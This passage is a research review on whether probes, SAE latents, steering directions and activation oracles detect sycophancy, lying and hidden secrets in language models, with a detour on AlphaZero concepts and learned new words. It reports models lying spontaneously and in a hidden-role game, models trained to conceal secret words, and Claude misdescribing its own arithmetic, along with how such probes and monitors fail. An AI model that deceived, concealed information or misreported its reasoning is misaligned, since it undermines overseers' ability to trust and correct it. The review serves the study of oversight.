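Whether factual and opinion sycophancy shared a representation depended on the model. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual sycophancy had an AUROC of 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, and the reverse transfer gave 0.87. The two steering directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes reached only 0.61 and 0.70 on the other kind, and the similarity was −0.11. Each kind of sycophancy in Llama also changed more when steered with its own direction. The rate of factual sycophancy changed by 22 percentage points with the factual direction and 11 with the opinion direction, while opinion sycophancy changed by 59 points with the opinion direction and 19 with the factual direction.

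A direction for "giving in to the user" may therefore cover both kinds of sycophancy in Gemma, while Llama seems to have a narrower direction for each. Two models are too few to tell whether this difference comes from their size, their training or something else. Baez and colleagues balanced conversation lengths and used the same phrases for pushing back, but they warn that the datasets may still differ.

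In five models, Pandey found that agreement on matters of opinion used many of the same attention heads as factual sycophancy, but the heads wrote the two in directions almost at right angles. Whether this counts as one representation depends on whether one counts heads or directions. Pandey's opinion prompts also contrasted agreeing with disagreeing, whereas Baez and colleagues' conversations always involved giving in after pressure. Giving in could be what the two kinds of sycophancy share in Gemma.

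### Probes trained on one kind of lie

Researchers studying deception have mostly asked whether a probe trained on one kind of lie recognises others. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on the language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B with examples of honest and deceptive replies, then tested the probes on four sets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that models had produced themselves. The table compares a linear probe about two thirds of the way through the model with a probe trained and tested within each set.

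| Set | What the model does when it lies | Transferred probe (AUROC) | Probe fitted within the set (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a question about a dangerous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
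| Harm-pressure report | Denies knowing the answer to such a question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe gives a randomly chosen honest answer a higher score than a randomly chosen lie 87% of the time. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would have an AUROC of about 0.5, so this one responds to some difference between the lies and the honest answers, but in the opposite direction from the training data. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.87, but one would need labelled examples to know to reverse them.

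Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of dangerous knowledge. However, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, point to a more ordinary cause, which is that the probe may give low scores to denials. In the Llama-3.3-70B version of the last set, 125 of the 139 lies denied having knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers did. A rule that looks only for a denial has an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that gave denials low scores would have an AUROC about as far below 0.5 as this rule's is above it, whatever the probe had learned about deception. The reversal also depends on the layer. Probes trained in the same way on Llama scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

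Moustafa and colleagues computed the high scores within each set from different activations, recorded after a follow-up question had asked whether the last response was deceptive. They also trained each probe on half of the set they tested it on, so it could use any difference in topic or wording between the lies and the honest answers. The scores show that the activations contain enough information to separate the two groups, but that information may not be about lying.

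Using SAE latents instead of ordinary activations made little difference. In Gemma 2 27B, a linear probe on latents scored 0.67 on the convincing game and 0.31 on the harm-pressure report, while a probe on ordinary activations scored 0.67 and 0.35. The dictionary may contain a latent for deception in general, but the probe did not identify one.

### One probe or many?

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that overseers should train separate probes for the kinds of deception that concern them. They place the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, then train a probe to tell which instruction preceded it. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance,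 and the choice of facts only 2.5%.

The standard instructions, which ask the model to pretend to be honest or deceptive, gave an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets. The best single alternative gave an average of 0.721. Choosing the best instruction for each set, from a list based on a psychological classification of deception, raised the average to 0.797. On one set where models lied under pressure about facts they knew, instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697.

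Part of this gain comes from hindsight, because picking the highest of many scores for each set favours lucky results. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that matched probes often did better than the standard one on artificial data where the kind of deception was known in advance. The matches also make some sense, since instructions about concealment helped most where models hid their abilities. "Pretend to be deceptive" therefore seems to pick out a narrower property than the word "deception" covers.

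Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLMs Lie?* that white lies, malicious lies, lies by omission and lies by commission are linearly separable in Llama-3.1-8B, and that each can be steered with its own direction. These kinds of lie could still share a feature, just as a model can distinguish terriers from poodles and still represent both as dogs.

There is also evidence of broad transfer. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies had an average AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even when the prompts were equally long. It also transferred between lies in role play and lies in a bluffing game. The evidence for the same pattern across model families was less clear once length was controlled. These tests vary the language and the form of the request, whereas Liars' Bench also varies what the lie is about and why the model tells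 it. A feature could easily generalise across languages and forms of request but not across subjects and motives.

### Lies with and without instructions

Most training examples come from models told to lie, but overseers are more concerned about deception that nobody requested. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. The spontaneous cases came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but didn't tell it to.

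The directions for spontaneous and instructed deception overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98% accuracy, averaged over deceptive and honest replies. Probes trained on instructed deception classified spontaneous deception with at most 89% accuracy, and only when they were trained on the last token of the prompt instead of the response.

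The difference was greater when probes had to identify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed examples recognised 99.5% of honest replies in the spontaneous set, but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. Some of the errors may be confusions between fabrication and omission. Even so, instructed deception looks like a poor sample of what the word "deception" covers, perhaps because probes can rely on traces of the instruction. Luikham also suggests that noisier labels in the spontaneous set may have kept probes trained on it from relying on features specific to that setting.

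For steering, the asymmetry was mostly reversed. Subtracting the instructed direction for fabrication lowered a judge's average score for instructed fabrication from 92.8 to 6.9 out of 100, while subtracting the spontaneous direction lowered it only to 37.8. These directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the directions for the two settings were almost unrelated (similarities of 0.05 and 0.01) and probes could barely detect spontaneous deception. So even within one setting, the direction that best detects deception differs from the one that best changes it. The study covers only one model. A language model wrote the scenarios, and another judged the replies.

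### Latents labelled "deception"

Instead of training a probe, an overseer could look up an SAE latent whose automatic label mentions deception. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested such latents in a game of hidden roles. The model plays the secret leader of one faction, which wins if the other players elect the model president. Just before the vote, the other players ask the model which side it is on. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

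In Gemma 2, latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected latents fired reliably, and its label concerned secrecy in interactions. The researchers also steered Llama 3.3 70B by turning more than 100 latents with deception-related labels up or down, but the model went on lying about its role. Turning down a banana latent did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

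The labels may still accurately describe the text they were based on, since passages that led to the label "deception and betrayal" are probably about deceivers. A latent can activate on stories of betrayal but not when the model itself generates a false statement. English uses "deception" for both the topic and the act, but predicting text does not obviously require a model to represent them together.

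DeLeeuw and colleagues ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, lost some records when a hosting service closed, and describe their findings as preliminary. They also prompted the models to play ruthlessly to win, so lies told in the game may differ from lies told to a real user.

Unlabelled latents were more successful in a simulation of share trading, where overall patterns of activity separated replies that carried out an illegal trade from refusals. But the latents that differed most between the two groups, once labelled, concerned topics such as securities regulation and code for executing trades, so the patterns could just reflect whether the model was making a trade.

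### Starting from a definition of lying

Al Zami and colleagues begin with the definition of a lie used in Liars' Bench: a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie. A false "I don't know" therefore combines a denial with knowledge of the answer. To find a direction for the knowledge, they used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places. They put the same denial after every question and subtracted the average activations:

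knowledge direction = average for answerable questions − average for unanswerable questions

The knowledge direction uses no examples of lies, and the wording of the reply cannot affect it because the reply never changes. The test used 190 replies from Llama-3.3-70B that all read "I do not know the answer," 78 of which were lies. The knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.793, above the 0.733 that marks the top 2.5% of random directions. It also beat random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen2.5-72B, but not on Gemma-3-27B, which had only 34 lies. An ordinary probe did about as well on Llama (0.779). The lies and the honest denials also answered different questions, so a difference in topic could explain part of the result.

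A second direction transferred better across Liars' Bench as a whole. To find it, the researchers had the model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted the average activation for the honest characters from the average for the deceptive ones. On Llama, this persona direction had an average AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the others. It also outperformed those probes on Mistral and Gemma, but did worse on Qwen (0.453 against 0.559).

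These results don't show that the persona direction represents lying. On Llama's identical denials it scored 0.721, no better than the best random directions, so its success on false denials came largely from their wording. When false denials of knowledge were left out, a similar direction based on flatterers and blunt critics, with no deceptive characters, ranked lies better than the persona direction did (0.936 against 0.917). The words people would use for the two sets of roles, "deceptive" and "sycophantic", are therefore unreliable labels for what the directions pick up.

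### Several features, flawed data or the wrong definition

Flawed training data explain part of the problem, including some of the most striking results. When nearly all the lies in a dataset are denials, a probe's score may reflect denial more than lying. On Llama, a probe trained on five kinds of data did about as well as the persona direction once false denials were left out (0.915 against 0.917), so varied training examples can help a good deal. But data alone cannot easily explain why factual and opinion sycophancy share a direction in Gemma but not in Llama, since Baez and colleagues built both models' datasets the same way.

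The definition matters most in borderline cases. DeLeeuw and colleagues count a lack of transparency as deception, while the definition in Liars' Bench covers only assertions, so a true but misleading answer is deceptive under the first definition but not a lie under the second. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model was told to pretend to be dishonest and its true statements were counted as lies because they went against what the user expected. A probe trained on these labels scored well below chance on ordinary true and false statements, with an AUROC of about 0.28. Some reversal is unsurprising, because a probe that tracks literal truth has to be wrong under one of the two definitions. A better definition can prevent such conflicts but does not guarantee a matching feature. The knowledge direction came from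 a clear definition and still failed on one model in four.

The strongest evidence for several features comes from another part of Ying and colleagues' work. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one type of truth (such as facts, logic or events in fiction) generally worked on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each of them. After the researchers removed the directions that worked across types, they still found directions that worked for one type but were close to chance on the rest. The model therefore has both broad and narrow directions, and a probe that fails on other types may have missed a broad one.

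But the success of the joint probe doesn't prove that the model has a single broad feature. If the model represents one kind of lie along a direction *u* and another along a perpendicular direction *v*, a probe trained on either kind will do no better than chance on the other, but a probe along *u* + *v* will detect both. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. When they steered the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, most narrow directions increased its preference for correct answers and the general direction reduced it, though the effects were small and the test used only factual questions. Several partly overlapping features therefore seem the most likely explanation for most of the failures, with flawed data exaggerating the differences between them. "Deception" would then be broader than some of these features and only partly overlap with others, such as a feature for false statements that also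 responds to honest mistakes.

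## Concepts for which people had no word

A feature that matches no single word may still be easy to understand and to describe in a short phrase. Some vision latents, for example, responded to the narrow space between two objects. People might learn to recognise other features without being able to describe them, or fail to learn them at all. Chess is a good place to look for such features, because programs have long played better than any human and it is fairly easy to check whether a move is good.

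### Finding directions in AlphaZero's search

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search explores possible continuations. Much of what the network learned is familiar to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) describes probes that could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations.

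In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another, and assumed that AlphaZero's network represents it as a direction.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Choosing well in these positions probably depends on something that AlphaZero learned late in its training. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that the search preferred with sequences that it rated lower. They then looked for a direction *v* whose dot product with the activation was at least as high in the preferred sequence (+) as in the others (−), at every step *t*:

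*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

Suppose that each activation has just two numbers. The preferred sequence produces (2, 5) and then (3, 5), and a worse one produces (1, 5) and then (1, 6). The direction (1, 0) meets the condition, with scores of 2 and 3 against 1 and 1, whereas (0, 1) fails at the second step. Among the directions that met the condition, the researchers chose the one with the smallest L1 penalty, which keeps most of its components at zero. (A direction made up entirely of zeros also meets the condition as published, so the working version presumably requires a minimum margin.)

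Next, the researchers tested whether a weaker player could learn each concept. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

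To test for novelty, they ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through the network, and the same number from AlphaZero's games. From each set of activations they computed a list of basic directions, and tried to rebuild the concept's direction from *k* of them:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1%. At these rates, fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

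The novelty filter shows only that patterns from AlphaZero's games describe a direction better than patterns from grandmasters' games do. An idea could pass even if players know it but rarely use it in their games, or if it is a new mixture of old ideas. The teachability filter discards anything a weaker network can't learn from a few examples, so the study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans would be unable to learn.

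### Teaching four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the four players who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

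| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. With eight gains and two losses that add up to a net 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts has to be at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three times its standard error, rather than about seven times.

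A bigger weakness is that the grandmasters had no control group, although the AI student did. Nobody took the second test without the lesson, or after studying AlphaZero's moves in random positions. After seeing a dozen solutions that look unnatural, a player may simply start looking for unnatural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that players of this strength look for such moves anyway. Some of the improvement may also have been luck, since the player with the lowest first score gained the most and the player with the highest gained the least. However, the players may have learned more than their scores show. According to the earlier version of the paper, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round and then chose a different one, which counted as a mistake.

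### Familiar ideas in new combinations

One player went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that advance, the same sacrifice loses. In another puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn that sheltered its own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural".

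Chess players have words for all the parts of these plans, such as provoking a weakness, sacrificing the queen and gaining space, but no word for whatever makes AlphaZero's network treat the two positions alike. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting tactical weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. Many good plans would fit that description, so it is probably much broader than the concept. They concede that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common.

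A strong player may therefore be able to partly learn the concept from examples before anyone can describe it well, much as people could locate some vision features but not describe them. But two correct answers out of four is weak evidence, and another concept, about playing for space while behind in material, did not transfer. According to the earlier version, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in a later one.

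### The case for new words

Schut and colleagues taught with examples to avoid the need for words, but they suggest that a truly novel concept may require a new term. Hewitt and colleagues' position paper centers on this idea. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they share words such as "fork" and "pin", and people who want to discuss a machine's concepts would need shared words too. A new word can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

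They consider a word good if it has a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to use again, while "thing" applies to so much that it tells the listener almost nothing. Successful new words, such as "doomscroll", lie somewhere in between. Explanations of a model also need a useful level of abstraction. A full record of its computations is exact but far too detailed to discuss, and the remark that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is too vague to predict its next move. This test is much like Rosch's account of the basic level, but it has no formula. People find out whether a word is at the right level by seeing whether it stays in use.

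They also warn that a familiar label can give researchers false confidence. Researchers tend to see human-like concepts in networks, and someone who has labelled a unit "sentiment" has little reason to keep checking how it differs from sentiment. The "deception" latents that stayed inactive while a model lied suggest that this danger is real. But a new word can also mislead, because it implies that a unit represents one thing when it may respond to several unrelated things.

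A phrase may also serve as well as a new word. Hewitt and colleagues give the Dutch *gezelligheid* as one example of a word that English lacks, but they explain it in about a dozen words, as a kind of warmth and cosiness in company. They reply that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. That is a good argument for the convenience of new words, but it doesn't show that anyone understands the new word better than the phrase. For a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", the phrase is already exact, and a new word would need it as a definition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly proposes that new terms are useful where existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved.

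Another objection is that a new word is limited by the examples that define it. In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues had the language model Gemma score several of its own answers to each question. They trained a new word on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, to capture what Gemma treats as "good". When prompts asked for something "extremely" good in this sense, the answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own scale, compared with 3.2 when prompts asked for something "extremely not" good. Gemma refused, on safety grounds, to give an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe. Refusals were often its lowest-scoring answers, so "not good" may have come to mean "refusal" partly because of which answers were in the sample.

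### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this method more thoroughly. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new token to Gemma 3 4B and initially gave it the embedding of an ordinary word, either "accurate" or "single". They added the request "Give me a … answer", with the new token in the gap, to 700 questions, and paired answers that had a chosen property with Gemma's usual answers. They then trained only the new embedding to make answers with the property more likely. Because the rest of the model was frozen, it behaves exactly as before when the token isn't in the prompt.

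They measured how much of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each new word reproduced:

gap closed = (new score − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for a "single-sentence" word averaged 1.2. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's answers averaged 1.9 sentences, which closes 98% of the gap.

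The researchers then asked Gemma twelve questions about what each new word meant, and used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to condense the answers into one instruction. To check the instruction, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured the result on the same scale, a test they call plug-in evaluation. They also asked for synonyms and tested each one separately.

| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
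|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, a description in ordinary English worked nearly as well as the new word, which supports the objection that a phrase may be enough. But people already had words for all seven properties. In a further experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that have a higher probability than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. With this word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A phrase defines this property exactly but would not help a person recognise an answer that has it.

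The new words were also less flexible than ordinary ones. Five of them were trained with a single form of request. On average, they closed 101% of the gap when the test used the same request, but 52% when it combined two of the words. Training with more varied requests raised the 52% to 76%. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found a similar problem with the language model Mistral 7B. Their word for child-friendly answers closed 69% of the gap when used on its own, but 23% when combined with a word for short answers.

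### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms for the "single-sentence" word, it replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack" and "absence" among others. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, the average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, 65% of the way to a single sentence. Gemma's tiramisu recipe shrank to a few words: mascarpone, coffee, ladyfingers, repeat. The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

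Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems to people unrelated to the new word but affects a model in much the same way. Not every odd noun has this effect, since "record", which Gemma also suggested, left the average at 42.8 sentences. However, nobody asked people what a "lack answer" might be, and some might well guess a meagre one. Gemma and Gemini also come from the same company, so the synonym may not work on other models.

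Mistral gave sensible synonyms for the child-friendly word, such as "childlike" and "simple", but it also gave a made-up word, "Poornessily", which it explained as making things easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to reproduce the new token, which it had never seen in an answer during training, and got it wrong.

### Can a model define its own concept?

Gemma's definition of the "single-sentence" word was false, because the token isn't Greek and the training examples had nothing to do with "without". But one of the synonyms still worked as a prompt. Plug-in evaluation can therefore show that a description changes a model's behaviour in the right direction, but not that a person reading it will understand the concept.

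A high score doesn't show that the scope is right either. The training examples for the "wrong" word were factually wrong or badly flawed answers, but the description told the model, among other things, to reply with a random word or a string of characters. The description closed 127% of the gap, presumably because nonsense is not a correct answer. Someone who relied on it would expect gibberish and could miss a plausible falsehood.

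Gemma's replies also showed traces of the embeddings from which training started. The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone" as synonyms. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

Some of the successful descriptions may owe more to Gemma's behaviour than to its definitions. Gemma once described flattering answers, plainly wrongly, as "almost robotic" and neutral in tone, but most of its other replies flattered the questioner. Gemini read all the replies and could have inferred the meaning from the flattery. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like". One way to check would be to give Gemini ordinary answers that Gemma produced with the new word and see whether its description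 was as good.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) includes a related control. The researchers had trained a few tokens to help a model detect objects in specialised images, such as medical scans. They asked the model to describe the objects, with and without these tokens in the prompt, and turned each set of descriptions into new instructions. Comparing how well the model detected objects with each set of instructions shows how much the learned tokens contributed beyond the benefit of asking for descriptions.

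A model's descriptions are more useful when researchers can test many of them against data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) started with number sequences from a model instructed to love a particular animal. They trained 128 embeddings to predict these sequences, put them where a model's instructions normally go, and asked the model to write out its instructions. Sometimes it returned only a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant", so they built the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predicted the numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the final text named the right animal.

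Some other search methods found gibberish that predicted the numbers almost as well as the readable descriptions did. The error was 0.452 for the gibberish, 0.437 for the readable descriptions and 0.523 with no instructions. But the gibberish never named the animal and hardly changed which animal the model preferred. With the readable descriptions, the model chose the right animal 88% of the time.

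Hu and colleagues could recognise a correct description because the answer was an ordinary word such as "cat". A concept with no name has no such answer, so overseers would have to check whether the description predicts new cases, including cases where the concept does not apply.

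## Models trained to answer questions about activations

When asked how it reached an answer, a model may only describe how people usually solve the problem, because ordinary training does not teach it to report its own features. Researchers have therefore trained models to describe activations in words, either their own or another model's.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which the reply was wrong. Anthropic's researchers traced the features that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the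 number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither path carries a 1, because the rough estimate already puts the answer in the right range.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so it can't rule out a carrying step elsewhere.

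"Ends in 5" is an ordinary phrase, but the "6 + 9" feature has no everyday name. The full study, published in Anthropic's online research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, tested features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A perfect "6 + 9" feature would fire on 200 of them, a fifth of the sums that end in 5. The feature also fires well outside arithmetic problems, as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The "6 + 9" feature therefore covers only a few addition problems but also some bibliographies. The researchers found no feature for "carrying", although it is a familiar word.

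### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is a second model that learns to answer questions about the activations of a first model, the target. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of its target by training a small set of additional weights. To ask about three activations from layer 18, they wrote a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" and inserted one activation at each of the first three question marks. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation *h* at that position becomes

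*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *v* is the target's activation and the double bars stand for length. If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 2), the result is (3, 9). It would be the same if *v* were (0, 20). The oracle thus receives the proportions in which features are present, but not the overall strength of the activation.

The training data consist of about a million examples of three types:

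- Questions about a conversation in which the target had special instructions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", with answers such as "Formal and professional".
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, for instance whether a review is positive.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

The first two types depend on categories that someone chose in advance. An oracle trained on labelled reviews learns to answer "yes" for reviews labelled "positive", even if the target's own feature has a different boundary. Predicting tokens imposes no categories, but the correct answer is a piece of text rather than a description of a property. An oracle can still combine familiar words into a new phrase, but it gets no reward for finding one that fits a nameless feature.

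Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could read information the target was hiding. In one test, they used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting activations. In another test, the oracle identified the secret instruction the target was following 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles were not trained on activations from these altered copies. But the secret words were all ordinary nouns such as "gold" and "moon", so the test cannot show what an oracle does with a concept that has no word.

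### Reading the activation or rebuilding the text

An oracle can answer correctly without learning anything about how the target represents a concept. Suppose the target reads a question about the currency of the United States. If the oracle can recover the text of that question from the activation, it can answer "the dollar" using what it learned in its own training, even if the target could not answer the question.

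Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility with an earlier reader of the same kind in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* On six sets of factual questions, the reader averaged 64% with activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. The ordinary copy again averaged about 64% when given these reconstructions. When the reader had information that the target lacked, it often used that information to answer.

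This confound matters for comparing features with words because the words in a reader's answers could reflect the reader's categories instead of the target's. If a target had a single feature for dogs and wolves, a reader that reconstructs the text would still answer "dog" for one passage and "wolf" for another, and an overseer might conclude that the target distinguishes them.

One way to avoid the confound is to ask about something that is not in the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained target models on invented facts about fictional people, then gave the reader activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The earlier reader did not do significantly better than chance. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of this test, their oracles scored about 14% on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, while untrained readers scored about 5% on the open models. The oracles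 therefore recover some information that is not in the text, but they miss most of it on this test.

### Vague answers and poor confidence

Early oracles often gave answers too general to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the training answers. Many of the original questions ask for details that the activations may not retain from a complicated prompt, so training on them encourages the oracle to guess or stay vague.

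They replaced these questions with new ones about the target's own step-by-step reasoning. A language model split the reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausible to answer from the activations. On their set of tests, where 0 is chance, this change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Reading several layers at once, training on text that the target had written and inserting activations more strongly raised it to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Invented details at first became more common because the oracle was making more specific claims, but the later changes reduced them. Bauer and colleagues expect natural language autoencoders, which are readers trained by reconstruction, to provide a better starting point because nobody has to write answers for them in advance.

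An oracle may also have the right word available without producing it. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on secret words and found accuracies between 17% and 65%. In free text, generic words such as "secret" took probability away from the correct word. When they gave the oracle 20 candidates and compared the candidates' probabilities, accuracy rose for every oracle and more than doubled for one. This method requires an overseer to know the possible answers, which they don't when a concept has no name.

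Asking an oracle how confident it is does not help either. For one target whose hidden word was "blue", the oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer. Agreement between repeated answers was more informative. When Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers, the correct word made up 75% of them in the first case, and the incorrect word made up 10% in the second. Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, which raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four fifths of the cases. However, checking for agreement cannot reveal a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

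### A concept the oracle learns not to report

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a consistent mistake of this kind. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained a separate oracle on activations from each copy. The oracles were worse at naming the secret of the copy they were trained on than other secrets, although the researchers had expected that they might specialise in it. For copies that gave hints and had trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret.

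The oracle's own activations still contained information about the word, since a probe could identify it from them at a rate far above chance. When the researchers removed the oracle's additional weights from layers 18 to 23, the oracle became much more likely to answer with the word. Which word an oracle failed to report also depended on its training. When a target hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

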